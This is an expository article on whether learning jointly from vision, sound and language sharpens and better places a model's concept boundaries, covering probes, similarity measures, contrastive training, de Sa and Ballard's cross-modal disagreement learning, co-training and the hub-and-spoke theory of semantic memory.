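# Vision, sound and language in combination: does joint learning sharpen a model's concepts?

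## Concepts, their boundaries and how they are measured in learned models

Multimodal models learn from more than one kind of input, or *modality*, usually some mixture of images or video, sound, and language. Engineers build them for practical reasons. For example, a system that answers questions about a video has to take in the video. Learning from several modalities might also improve a model's concepts. A model whose categories must fit pictures, sounds and words together has fewer ways to go wrong than one trained on pictures alone, so its concepts might be better divided and less tied to any one modality. Researchers dispute whether this happens, partly because "better concepts" can mean several things.

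Dogs and wolves look alike. A German shepherd is closer in outline to a grey wolf than to a beagle. But dogs mostly bark and wolves mostly howl, and the two have different names. A model that learns only from photographs has to separate them by appearance, where they differ least. If it also learns from recordings and captions, it can use the differences in sound and name.

An *encoder* is a network, or part of one, that turns raw input of one modality into a *representation*, a vector of numbers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation as a function $f$ that assigns such a vector to every input, and characterises it by the similarity between each pair of inputs, measured as the inner product $\langle f(x_i), f(x_j)\rangle$. In the working sense that most of this research uses, a model has a concept of wolves if its vectors for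 wolves lie close together and away from its vectors for other things, even if no single entry in the vector stands for "wolf". The *concept boundary* is the surface that separates inputs the model treats as wolves from inputs it treats as dogs.

### Sharp, well placed, shared

A boundary is sharp if dogs and wolves fall into two tight clusters with empty space between them. It is well placed if one cluster holds the dogs and the other the wolves. It is shared across modalities if the surface that divides dog photographs from wolf photographs also divides barks from howls. These properties are easy to confuse, but none of them implies another.

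*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced a method for explaining a classifier's individual predictions and tested it in a well-known experiment. The experimenters hand-picked 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from an existing image network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The experimenters had deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of which were correct. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or background as a possible cue. After the students read explanations of the same predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

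That classifier has a clean boundary between snow and no snow. It was trained on only twenty photographs, but the same problem occurs with larger datasets. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) describes Waterbirds, a standard benchmark that pastes birds onto backgrounds of land or water, with the background matching the label in 95% of training images. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) reports that models that rely too heavily on such a shortcut can be accurate on average but no better than random guessing where the correlation disappears or reverses. The paper also proves, for a small two-layer network whose true task is harder than the shortcut, that the shortcut inevitably dominates when the correlation is as strong as possible, as it was in the husky photographs.

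Intuitively, joint learning should help a model that relies on snow to recognise wolves, because a recording of a howl contains no snow. But a caption reading "wolf in the snow" can share the image's confound. A second modality corrects a misplaced boundary only if it lacks the confound that misplaced it.

### Measuring sharpness

The usual measure of sharpness compares the spread between categories with the spread inside them. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) writes out the two quantities for $C$ categories, where category $j$ has $t_j$ examples with representations $f_i$ and mean $\mu_j$:

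$$V_{\text{within}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{t_j}\sum_{i\in j}\lVert f_i-\mu_j\rVert^2,\qquad V_{\text{between}}=\frac{1}{C(C-1)}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}\lVert \mu_j-\mu_k\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose the husky classifier represented each picture by a single number, the share of snow in it, with two wolves at 0.8 and 1.0 and two huskies at 0.0 and 0.2. The means are 0.8 apart, so $V_{\text{between}}$ is 0.64. $V_{\text{within}}$ is 0.01, which makes the ratio 64. This is a very high score, even though the boundary is based only on snow and not on any feature of the animals.

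Another common index, $R^2$, is one minus the ratio of the average cosine distance within classes to the average cosine distance overall. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) shows that $R^2/(1-R^2)$ is the ratio of between-class to within-class variance, so an $R^2$ of 0.8 means four times as much variance between classes as within them. Between-class variance here is the variance of the class means. With two categories, the pairwise formula above gives a ratio four times as large for the same points, so ratios from different papers are not directly comparable.

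Even a well-placed boundary can be too sharp. *Get the Best of Both Worlds* (2023) cites earlier evidence that greater class separation is associated with features that transfer less well to new tasks. In its own experiments, which represent each class with a subspace instead of a single direction, separation fell and transfer improved as the dimension of the subspace grew. This is probably because a model that maps all wolves to one point loses the differences among them, which a later task may need.

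Within-class spread does sometimes reveal a shortcut. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024) finds that, on deliberately biased data, examples that contradict the shortcut keep a class's representations from converging. A few wolves on grass, for instance, would spread out the wolf cluster. When the data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, as with the huskies, this extra spread does not appear.

### Probes within and across modalities

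A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on a model's frozen representations and tested on held-out examples. Its accuracy measures how easily a category can be read from those representations. Ogata and Nakashima (2026), in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, assembled 31 concepts that can be both seen and heard, with 40 photographs and 40 recordings of each, so guessing scores about 3%. They probed Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that takes in image patches and audio frames without a separate encoder. On photographs, accuracy rose from 8.4% at the input to 95.5% at layer 21. On recordings, it rose from 5.2% at the input to 87.7% by layer 6, then fell to 36.1% by the last layer. Because accuracy varies this much between layers, any claim about whether a model "has" a concept needs to specify the layer.

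Sometimes one number from the vector is enough to distinguish a concept. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) examines an audio encoder in which the best single dimension for dog sounds has an AUC of 0.938, which means it ranks a random dog clip above a random non-dog clip about 94% of the time.

High probe accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Ogata and Nakashima tested this by adding noise to the image positions at one layer at a time while the model answered whether the pictured thing was alive. Noise at any layer up to 22 cut accuracy to 64.5%, the score for always giving the more common answer. Noise from layer 24 onward made almost no difference, so the answer no longer depends on anything a probe finds at those positions in the later layers. Researchers also supply the labels used to train a probe, so it can show that a line between dogs and wolves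 exists in the representation space, but not that the model itself divides the space there.

The *cross-modal probe* tests whether a concept's boundary is shared across modalities. Researchers train the probe on photographs of dogs and wolves, then test it on barks and howls without retraining. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) reviews the method's earlier use in brain imaging as a test of abstraction. One study in the review scanned people while they made or watched the gestures of rock, paper, scissors. In one parietal region, a classifier could identify the gesture when trained and tested on the same condition, but failed when trained on one condition and tested on the other. In Kaplan and colleagues' own work, a classifier trained on brain responses to the sounds of six objects could identify the same objects from responses to silent videos, and the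 reverse also worked.

Artificial networks show the same split. *Reading Between the Layers* (Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) tested three vision encoders of about a billion parameters on photographs of objects and pictures of the objects' printed names: CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, and DINO and MAE, which learn from images alone. Probes could identify both the objects and the words in all three encoders. A probe trained on photographs worked on words, or the reverse, only in CLIP, and only in roughly the last tenth of the network's depth. Both kinds of input were images, so the result is only indirect evidence about transfer between sight and sound.

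Kaplan and colleagues advise reporting results for both directions of training and testing, since one often works better than the other and a researcher could report only the better result. Karki and colleagues average the two, which prevents this selective reporting but hides any difference between them.

A failed cross-modal probe is harder to interpret than a successful one. Suppose a probe places dog photographs at +1 and wolf photographs at −1 on an axis, with a threshold of 0. If barks land at +5 and howls at +3, the probe labels every sound "dog" and scores 50%, even though the same axis separates barks from howls and a threshold of 4 would score 100%. Such offsets occur in real models, and researchers call the separation of image and text representations within a supposedly common space the *modality gap*.

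### Comparing whole arrangements

Cross-modal probes also require both modalities to share one set of coordinates. Separately trained encoders do not share coordinates, so the seventh number in one encoder's vector does not correspond to the seventh in the other's, and the vectors may differ in length. Measures of *representational similarity* avoid this problem by comparing how each encoder arranges the same $n$ items. Let the matrices $X$ and $Y$ contain the two encoders' representations, with one row per item.

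Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, computes the dissimilarity of every pair of items in each space and correlates the two lists by rank:

$$\text{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho_{\text{Spearman}}\big(\text{pairs of }D_X,\ \text{pairs of }D_Y\big).$$

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, works from inner products. With every column shifted to mean zero, its linear form is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

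where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is high when pairs with a large inner product in one space also have a large one in the other.

Mutual nearest neighbours, the measure Huh and colleagues adopted, looks only at who is near whom. If $N_X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in $X$, then

$$\text{mKNN}_k(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

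They preferred it because CKA showed only a weak trend and also counts similarities between unrelated things, such as, in their example, an orange and Bill Gates. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes an older, stricter usage, in which two points are mutual neighbours only if each is among the other's nearest neighbours.

A made-up example with five animals shows how the score behaves. Each animal has one position based on how it looks and another based on how it sounds, and $k$ is 2.

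| Animal | By look | By sound | Two nearest by look | Two nearest by sound | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 0 | 0 | Labrador, shepherd | Labrador, shepherd | 1 |
| Labrador | 1 | 1 | beagle, shepherd | beagle, shepherd | 1 |
| German shepherd | 4 | 2.5 | grey wolf, Arctic wolf | Labrador, beagle | 0 |
| Grey wolf | 5 | 8 | shepherd, Arctic wolf | Arctic wolf, shepherd | 1 |
| Arctic wolf | 6.5 | 9 | grey wolf, shepherd | grey wolf, shepherd | 1 |

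The average is 0.8, compared with a chance level of $k/(n-1) = 0.5$ for unrelated arrangements. On the same positions, RSA gives 0.82 and linear CKA gives 0.86. A similarity score over a whole set of items can be high even when the boundary of interest moves, as it does here. By appearance, the widest gap is between the Labrador and the shepherd, which groups the shepherd with the wolves. By sound, the widest gap is between the shepherd and the grey wolf.

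The grey wolf's perfect overlap is also partly an accident, because the set has only one other wolf and so the grey wolf's second neighbour has to be a dog in both spaces. With $k=1$, its only neighbour is the shepherd by look and the Arctic wolf by sound, and the score drops to 0.6. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found the same effect at scale. The usual test, which *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) also follows, uses 1,024 image-caption pairs and $k=10$, so an item's ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of the set. Koepke and colleagues measured a score of 0.135 on such a set for one vision model and one language model, where chance is about 0.01. When they kept $k$ at 10 but searched 15 million items for neighbours, the score was 0.008. A score from the small set is evidence that two models agree on rough categories, such as animals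 against buildings, but much weaker evidence that they agree on finer ones, such as dogs against wolves.

CKA and RSA can also mislead. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the ordinary CKA estimate is above zero even for unrelated representations, and that this bias grows with the number of vector dimensions relative to the number of items. Wider models therefore look more alike than they are. Reporting the best match over all pairs of layers inflates any of these scores further, and more so for deeper models. Koepke and colleagues add that CKA mainly reflects a few broad directions of variation, while RSA compares the full ordering of pairwise similarities, so two models can score high on one and low on the other.

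Measured agreement between models depends on the data as well as the models. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) found that averaging several captions of the same item increased neighbour overlap between a vision model and each of 16 language models. Some of the apparent disagreement between vision and language therefore comes from captions that leave out too much detail.

### How training ties modalities together

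A *joint constraint* is any training objective that makes representations of different modalities agree with or predict one another. Contrastive learning is the most direct. Each training batch contains $N$ matched pairs, say photographs with representations $u_i$ and recordings with representations $v_i$, and the model minimises the InfoNCE loss,

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s(u_i,v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s(u_i,v_j)/\tau)},$$

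where $s$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ a small positive number, the temperature. Most versions add the same term with the two modalities swapped. Take a batch of two pairs, a dog with its bark and a wolf with its howl, and set $\tau$ to 0.1. If the dog photograph has similarity 0.8 to the bark and 0.6 to the howl, its term in the loss is 0.13. If the two similarities are equal, the term is 0.69. Training thus pushes the dog photograph away from the howl, and in doing so can separate it from wolf photographs it closely resembles. But the loss contains pairs and no categories. With two dogs in one batch, it pushes each dog's photograph away from the other dog's bark, which works against a single concept of dog.

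Clustering supplies something closer to categories. The experimenter groups recordings by the similarity of their representations, then trains a vision encoder to predict each recording's group from the matching video. If barks and howls fall into different groups, the vision encoder has to find some visible difference between the animals that make them. But if the recordings group by wind noise, the encoder learns to predict wind instead. The two senses can then swap roles, with groups of videos supplying the labels for an audio encoder. An older algorithm in the same family minimises the disagreement between the labels that two senses assign.

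Large multimodal language models mostly rely on next-token prediction. Ogata and Nakashima describe models such as Chameleon, which converts an image into 1,024 discrete codes and places them in one sequence with the text. Training minimises $-\sum_t \log p(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$, which falls as the model assigns higher probability to each item $z_t$ given everything before it. Other designs insert continuous image or audio features into the sequence and usually train the model to predict only the text. Both approaches link the modalities more loosely than contrastive learning does. A photograph of a wolf and a recording of a howl must both make the word "wolf" likely, but the objective doesn't require their internal representations to be close to each other.

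### Grounding and abstraction

*Grounding* is a connection between a word's representation and perceptual information about what the word refers to. *Abstraction* is how far a learned category's representation stays the same when the modality or the surface detail changes. A model can have either without the other, though advocates of multimodal training tend to promise both together. The billion-parameter DINO encoder that Karki and colleagues tested abstracts from surface detail, since it recognises a printed word across fonts, sizes and backgrounds, but their probes find almost nothing that links the word to photographs of the thing it names. Conversely, a model could connect the word "wolf" firmly to the look of wolves but represent howls in an unrelated part of its space. The word would be grounded in sight, but the model's concept of a wolf would still depend on whether the wolf is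 seen or heard.

Researchers disagree about how models come to have abstract concepts with well-placed boundaries. One view is that each sense provides labels for the others, so the difference between a bark and a howl can serve as the label that photographs of dogs and wolves lack. Another view credits a hub connected to every sense, which becomes abstract because it has to encode what a wolf's appearance, howl and name have in common. Others hold that language sets the boundaries, since the words "dog" and "wolf" mark a distinction that a learner might never draw from pictures. Huh and colleagues instead propose, in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", that image and text models converge on the same representation as they get larger, even when they are trained separately.

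## The view that the senses teach each other where categories divide

A classifier usually learns where to divide its categories from labels, such as "cow" on a picture of a cow. People and other animals learn most of their categories without labels. De Sa (1994) argued in *Learning Classification with Unlabeled Data* that the other senses can take the place of labels. People often hear a moo when they see a cow. If one network sorts pictures and another sorts sounds, the category the sound network assigns to the moo can serve as the label for the picture, and vice versa.

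De Sa and Ballard develop the idea most fully in *Category Learning Through Multimodality Sensing* (1998). They start from the observation that cows and horses are easier to tell apart by sight and sound together than by either alone. Their model has a separate classifier for each sense, and the two exchange only their final classifications. The obvious alternative, looking for clusters in one long vector that joins both inputs, would need both inputs every time, whereas people can recognise a cow by sight alone. Modelling the full joint distribution could in principle handle a missing input, but it would require far too many parameters when the inputs have hundreds of dimensions.

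### How the algorithm moves a border

Each classifier has a set of prototypes, which are points in its own input space, each with a class label. A new input gets the label of the nearest prototype, so the concept boundary runs midway between neighbouring prototypes with different labels. The classifier moves the boundary by moving the prototypes.

The algorithm first clusters each sense's inputs separately to place the prototypes. It then gives the same label to prototypes that tend to be active together. For example, the prototype nearest most moos shares a label with the prototype nearest most pictures of cows. The labels are arbitrary at this stage, so this one could be "class 3" instead of "cow". The algorithm then improves the borders between classes by reducing the *disagreement error*, the fraction of paired inputs to which the two classifiers give different labels.

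With two classes and one measurement per sense, the error is easy to write down. Let class A lie mostly to the left of class B in both senses, and let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the two borders. Then

$$E(b_1,b_2)=\Pr(x_1<b_1,\ x_2>b_2)+\Pr(x_1>b_1,\ x_2<b_2).$$

No class label appears in this formula. A learner can estimate it by counting.

To reduce disagreement between the senses, the algorithm adjusts its prototypes only when an input falls close to a border. It moves the prototype of the class the other sense assigns towards the input, and moves the competing prototype away. Suppose the visual classifier has a cow prototype at 2 and a horse prototype at 6, so the border is at 4. A picture at 4.3, which counts as a horse, arrives with a moo. With a step of 0.1, the cow prototype moves to 2.1 and the horse prototype to 6.1, which shifts the border to 4.1. A few more such pairs would put the picture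 on the cow side. The same rule applies when the two senses agree about an input near the border, so the border settles only where the other sense assigns nearby inputs to the two classes equally often.

This is almost exactly LVQ2.1, an existing supervised method, except that it uses the other sense's output instead of the true label. *Minimizing Disagreement for Self-Supervised Classification* (de Sa, 1994) derives the one-dimensional version from the slope of $E$.

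### Finding a division that neither sense shows alone

De Sa and Ballard illustrate the gain with two equally common classes. In each sense, class A has a mean of −0.5 and class B a mean of 0.5, and both have the same standard deviation, $\sigma$. Within a class the two measurements are independent, so someone who already knows that an animal is a cow can't predict how it sounds any better by looking at it.

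A learner with one sense sees only the sum of two overlapping bell curves. That sum has a dip in the middle only if the means are more than two standard deviations apart, so here the dip disappears once the standard deviation $\sigma$ reaches 0.5. A learner with paired measurements can average two independent measurements of the same object, which keeps the class means in place but divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt2$. The dip in the joint distribution therefore lasts until $\sigma$ is about 0.71. When $\sigma$ is between 0.5 and 0.71, the pairs show a dip between the two classes that neither sense shows alone.

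The algorithm can use most of this evidence but not all of it. If both borders sit at the same position $b$, the disagreement is

$$E(b,b)=q_A(1-q_A)+q_B(1-q_B),$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the shares of each class that fall to the left of $b$. The correct border is at 0. Working out the formula for three spreads gives the following rates of disagreement.

| Position of both borders | $\sigma=0.4$ | $\sigma=0.5$ | $\sigma=0.6$ |
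|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 18.9% | 26.7% | 32.3% |
| 0.2 | 21.4% | 27.3% | 32.0% |
| 0.4 | 25.2% | 27.8% | 30.8% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

At a spread of 0.4 or 0.5, disagreement rises as the borders leave the correct position, so small steps that reduce disagreement bring them back. At 0.6, disagreement falls as soon as the borders move, so the same steps carry them away. De Sa and Ballard put the limit at "almost .6", and setting the second derivative of the formula to zero gives about 0.57. In the derivation, De Sa notes more generally that a suitable minimum may not exist even where a supervised learner could find the best border.

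The bottom rows of the table show the main difficulty with learning from agreement. If both borders move far enough to the right, both classifiers label everything a cow and never disagree. This answer is useless, but it produces less disagreement than the correct one, where the classifiers disagree on more than a quarter of the pairs at a spread of 0.5. The correct border is only ever a local minimum of disagreement, and the algorithm succeeds by starting near it and taking small steps.

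De Sa and Ballard keep the total strength of the connections to each output class fixed, which discourages all the prototypes from drifting to a single label. They also tried adding a similar term to the rule that moves the prototypes, but results on their data got slightly worse, perhaps because the term moved the local minimum. They say problems with more overlap between classes might need such a term.

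The second sense lets the algorithm put the border between classes in the right place, but it does not make the classes any sharper. At a spread of 0.5, the classes have no gap between them in either sense, and training does not create one, because the algorithm moves the prototypes and not the inputs.

### When the borrowed labels are wrong

A sense that serves as teacher makes mistakes of its own, and at first it may make many. De Sa and Ballard show that this need not matter. Let sense 1 mislabel a fraction $a$ of class A and a fraction $b$ of class B. If its mistakes are independent of what sense 2 receives, given the class, then the inputs that reach sense 2 with the label "A" have the density

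$$(1-a)\,P_A\,p_A(x_2)+b\,P_B\,p_B(x_2),$$

and those with the label "B" have the density

$$a\,P_A\,p_A(x_2)+(1-b)\,P_B\,p_B(x_2),$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the frequencies of the classes and $p_A$ and $p_B$ their true densities. Sense 2 puts its border where the two are equal. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$(1-2a)\,P_A\,p_A(x_2)=(1-2b)\,P_B\,p_B(x_2).$$

With true labels, the border would be where $P_A\,p_A=P_B\,p_B$. If $a=b$, and both are below one half, the factors cancel and the two borders are the same. A pupil whose teacher mislabels 30% of cows and 30% of horses can therefore still learn the best possible border, given enough examples.

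Unequal mistakes do shift the border. Take the two-class example again with a spread of 0.5, and let sense 1 have its border at 0.2 instead of 0. It then mislabels 8% of class A and 27% of class B. For these bell curves $p_A/p_B=e^{-4x_2}$, so sense 2 settles at

$$x_2=\tfrac14\ln\frac{1-2(0.081)}{1-2(0.274)}\approx 0.15 .$$

The pupil inherits a weaker form of the teacher's bias and gets about 17.0% of inputs wrong, compared with 15.9% at the correct border. When the roles swap, sense 1's border moves from 0.2 to about 0.12, and further rounds bring both borders back to 0. At a spread of 0.6, the borders move away from 0 instead. If the teacher's border is at 0.2, the pupil's moves to 0.25, the teacher's then moves to 0.31, and both continue towards assigning everything to class A. Even at a spread of 0.5, the same happens when both borders start beyond about 0.36.

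Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, prove a lemma that handles unequal error rates. If the learner knows the two rates, it can flip some of the labels at random until both classes are equally noisy. In the example, changing 16% of the "A" labels to "B" makes both error rates 23%, and the border returns to 0. This works whenever $a+b$ is less than 1, even if one of the rates exceeds one half. A learner that doesn't know the rates can try many amounts of flipping and compare the resulting classifiers on separate data. De Sa and Ballard's algorithm has no such correction and depends on the error rates being roughly equal.

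### Tests on vowels and spoken syllables

The 1994 experiments used recordings of ten English vowels from 75 men, women and children, and represented each recording by two numbers, the frequencies of the first two resonances of the vocal tract. Both "senses" received these measurements, so the experiment tested the algorithm rather than vision or hearing. In the first version, the two classifiers received different recordings of the same vowel. Average accuracy was 60% after the initial labelling, 75% after the borders had moved, and 76% after a second pass. Ordinary clustering followed by the best possible choice of labels reached 72%, and LVQ2.1, trained with the true labels, reached 80%.

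De Sa then changed the pairing so that, for instance, one classifier always heard "a" when the other heard "i". Each classifier's task was exactly as hard as before, but when one confused two vowels, the other could now usually tell them apart. Accuracy rose to 79%, one point short of the supervised method's 80%. This is the best evidence in the paper for the value of different senses, because the only change was which confusions coincided. Real speech has some of this structure, since sounds that are hard to tell apart by ear are often easy to tell apart on the lips, and vice versa. However, these figures are for the training data, and higher accuracy was possible on the task, since another researcher's supervised mixture model had reached 86.1%.

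The 1998 experiment used real video and audio. One speaker repeated the syllables "ba", "va", "da", "ga" and "wa" 118 times each in front of a camcorder. The classifiers were trained on the first 98 repetitions of each syllable and tested on the last 20. The sound classifier received 216 numbers per syllable, representing the energy in 24 frequency channels at nine moments. The visual classifier received 125 numbers, representing the amount of motion in 25 areas around the mouth over five frames. Neither classifier received syllable labels during training, though the experimenters set the number of classes to five.

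| Stage | Sound | Lip motion |
|---|---|---|
| After initial clustering and labelling | 56% | 66% |
| After the senses trained each other | 93% | 80% |
| Supervised training with true labels | 96% | 83% |

These are averages over 30 runs from different starting points. The starting figures already include some help from the pairing, which decides which prototypes share a label, so the rise from there comes from moving the borders and updating the labels as they move. The sound classifier gained 37 of the 40 points separating its starting accuracy from the supervised result. It also ended up far more accurate than the lip classifier it learned from, which never averaged more than 80%. This makes sense if the lip classifier's mistakes are spread fairly evenly over the syllables, because they then largely cancel at the border, as in the derivation above.

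De Sa and Ballard got slightly better results when they simulated a much larger dataset by pairing every recording of a syllable with every lip movement for that syllable. This pairing uses the true classes, so it tests what more data might achieve but is not a way to learn without labels. *COPER* (2024), a method for clustering data with several kinds of input, re-pairs items in a similar way but uses classes it estimates itself.

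A preliminary test with several speakers went less well. The visual task was much harder, and even supervised training reached only about 60% on lip motion. Pairing every sound with every lip movement of the same syllable again brought results close to the supervised level, but de Sa and Ballard concede that with several speakers this is weaker evidence of what more data would do. That is probably because a real voice comes with its speaker's face. Mixing the pairs breaks that link, which more recordings would not do, and keeps the two classifiers from agreeing on who is speaking instead of what the person says.

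Agreement also gives little guidance on how many categories there are. Merging "ba" with "va" in both classifiers cannot increase their disagreement and will usually reduce it. De Sa and Ballard tried two, three, four, six, seven and ten classes. On the training data, disagreement rose more steeply after five, but on the test data it rose smoothly, with no sign of the true number. The method can place a boundary between classes chosen in advance, but it has not yet been shown to determine whether that boundary should exist. This limits how much it explains about dogs and wolves. A learner that already has a class for each animal can use barks and howls to work out where to divide the pictures, but a learner with one class for both has no disagreement to correct.

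### Why more information can do harm

De Sa found in *Sensory Modality Segregation* (2003) that a more informative second input can help less, contrary to what we would expect if a second input helped by adding information. She split the sound and lip measurements from the syllable experiment into two parts each, then rearranged the four parts into artificial senses. With true labels, a classifier given only one part reached 89% or 91% for the sound parts and 83% or 77% for the lip parts, so all four were useful and the sound parts were the most useful.

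For each of the four, the best arrangement put all the sound on one side and all the lip motion on the other. That might only mean that the two halves of the sound work well together. To test whether mixing the senses did harm, de Sa compared networks in which one side received lip motion plus part of the sound with networks that left the extra sound out. Learning from agreement worked better without the extra sound in all but one comparison, where the difference was not significant. Yet the extra sound was good evidence about the syllable, because a supervised classifier did much better with lip motion and the first part of the sound than with lip motion alone.

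The explanation lies in the assumption that the two inputs are independent within a class. Neighbouring frequency channels in one recording rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the syllable, such as how loudly the speaker talked. De Sa found that most pairs of measurements had fairly low correlations within a syllable, but related sound measurements were highly correlated, as were related lip measurements. If two related channels feed opposite sides of the network, both classifiers can split the recordings by the level of those channels and agree almost perfectly, wherever they set the threshold.

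In the two-class example, correlation between the measurements quickly weakens the signal. At a spread of 0.5 with independent measurements, moving both borders away from the correct position raises disagreement by about 1.2 percentage points before it starts to fall. If the measurements have a correlation of 0.5 within each class, the rise shrinks to about 0.1 points, and a border through the middle of class B produces less disagreement than the correct one (18.5% against 19.2%). As the correlation approaches 1, the two senses disagree only about objects that lie almost exactly on the border. Disagreement is then lowest when the border sits where objects are rarest, a position that one sense could find by itself.

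De Sa concludes that different senses suit this kind of learning because their measurements are nearly independent for a given object, and suggests that the brain may benefit from processing them separately early on. The experiment used one speaker and one way of splitting the measurements, so the harm may be larger or smaller on other data. But the mechanism is general, because agreement favours any property that both inputs share.

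### Other ways to learn from agreement

Becker and Hinton had already trained networks without an external teacher in *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms* (1992). They assumed that different parts of the input have common causes in the world. Two small modules receive different parts and adjust until their outputs match. The parts may come from different senses, from one sense at different moments, or from neighbouring patches of one image. In their simulations, the modules received neighbouring patches of random-dot stereo images, and the network discovered depth with no prior knowledge of a third dimension.

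Their objective also deals with the trivial answer. *Learning Curves for Mutual Information Maximization* (2003) describes it as maximising the mutual information between the outputs of the two networks, which is

$$I(Y_1;Y_2)=H(Y_1)+H(Y_2)-H(Y_1,Y_2),$$

where the entropy $H$ measures how much an output varies. Two networks that always give the same constant answer agree completely but have zero entropy, so their mutual information is zero. To score well, the outputs must vary from one input to the next and still match. The 2003 analysis shows that, with enough data, maximising this quantity does recover the structure common to the two inputs, although learning can be slow. *The Role of Entropy and Reconstruction in Multi-View Self-Supervised Learning* finds the same two ingredients, varied outputs and outputs that one view can predict from the other, in several modern training methods.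 De Sa and Ballard's approach has a direct deep-network successor in *Self-Supervised Learning by Cross-Modal Audio-Video Clustering* (2020), which uses clusters of sounds as labels for video.

Blum and Mitchell's co-training starts from a few true labels. They wanted to find the home pages of university courses among 1,051 computer science web pages, and treated the words on a page and the words in links pointing to it as two views of the same page. Each view had its own classifier, and both began with the same 12 labelled pages. In every round, each classifier labelled the unlabelled page it was most confident was a course page and the three it was most confident were not, and added them to the shared training set. After 30 rounds, the combined classifier's error was 5.0%, compared with 11.1% for one trained only on the 12 pages. The page classifier improved more than the link classifier.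 Its error fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, while the link classifier's fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%, which Blum and Mitchell tentatively attribute to how few words a link contains.

They also prove that, if the two views are independent within each class and the category is learnable from noisy labels, unlabelled pairs can turn any slightly useful starting classifier into an accurate one. When the views are independent in this way, only four classifications make them agree on every example: the correct one, the correct one with its labels swapped, one that labels every page a course page, and one that labels none. The unlabelled data narrow the choice to these four, and a slight initial bias towards the correct one is enough to select it. De Sa points out that correlation between the views within a class harms co-training less than it harms her own algorithm, whose only supervision is the pairing.

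*Spectral Clustering with Two Views* (de Sa, 2005) compares the agreement method with the simpler method of joining both inputs and clustering them together, using a larger collection of university web pages with the same two views of each page. The pages were sorted into six groups without labels, and the result was scored by how mixed the groups were, where 0 is perfect and about 2.2 is no better than ignoring the content. When every page had both views, joining them scored 1.64 and the agreement method 1.66. The agreement method was clearly better on pages with only link text. When 90% of the pages had both views, it scored 1.83 on the link-only pages, against 1.95 for a method that clustered the complete pages jointly and assigned each incomplete page to the group of its nearest neighbour, and 2.04 for clustering by link text alone.

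## The view that abstract concepts come from a hub joining the senses

De Sa and Ballard's two classifiers exchange only labels, so the learner never forms a single representation of a cow that both sight and sound can activate. According to the hub-and-spoke theory of semantic memory, people do form such representations, and these make their concepts abstract. Semantic memory is general knowledge of what things are and what words mean, not memory of particular events. The "spokes" are brain regions that each handle one modality, and the "hub" is a region connected to all of them.

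The theory modifies a proposal by the German neurologist Carl Wernicke, who in 1900 described the concept of a rose as a set of firmly associated memory images, such as how a rose looks and feels. Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2004), in *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory*, turned this into a working network in which all the associations pass through one group of units.

### The argument for a hub

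The argument starts from the claim that no single sense groups things by kind. Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga (2026), in *Controlled Semantic Cognition*, give the example of a pear, which is shaped more like a lightbulb than an orange but tastes, smells and feels more like the orange. Rogers and colleagues checked the claim by comparing how people describe objects with how they draw them. In the descriptions, 62 objects formed three clear clusters of animals, fruits and manufactured objects. The animals were still separate in the drawings, but the fruits were mixed in with the manufactured objects.

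A second premise is that a thing's properties rarely appear all at once. A bird that is laying an egg is not flying, and someone may learn that birds have hollow bones only from a science lesson. Jackson, Rogers and Lambon Ralph (2021) use these examples in *Reverse-Engineering the Cortical Architecture for Controlled Semantic Cognition* to argue that a learner has to connect properties across many separate episodes.

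The third premise is that a hub, a group of units that has to translate every modality into every other, learns similarities more abstract than those in any one sense. When a pear comes into view, the other modalities receive only the hub's activity, so that activity must be enough to produce the pear's name, taste and feel. Pears and oranges share many of these outputs, so training makes their hub patterns more alike even though the fruits look different. It makes the patterns for pears and lightbulbs less alike, because the two have little in common except their outline. Similarities in the hub therefore come to reflect all of a thing's properties together.

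This third premise is the easiest to dispute. It holds only if the translations go through the same units, but a network with other routes between the senses might learn each translation separately.

### What the simulated hubs learn

The 2004 network has visual units, each standing for a visible property such as "has limbs", and verbal units, each standing for a name or a statement such as "can fly". The two groups connect only through hidden units. To train the network on a picture of a canary, the experimenters switch on the canary's visual units, let activity spread for several steps, remove the input and compare every visual and verbal unit with its correct value. They then adjust all the connections slightly to reduce the error. They train the network on names and descriptions in the same way. The training does not specify what the hidden units should represent.

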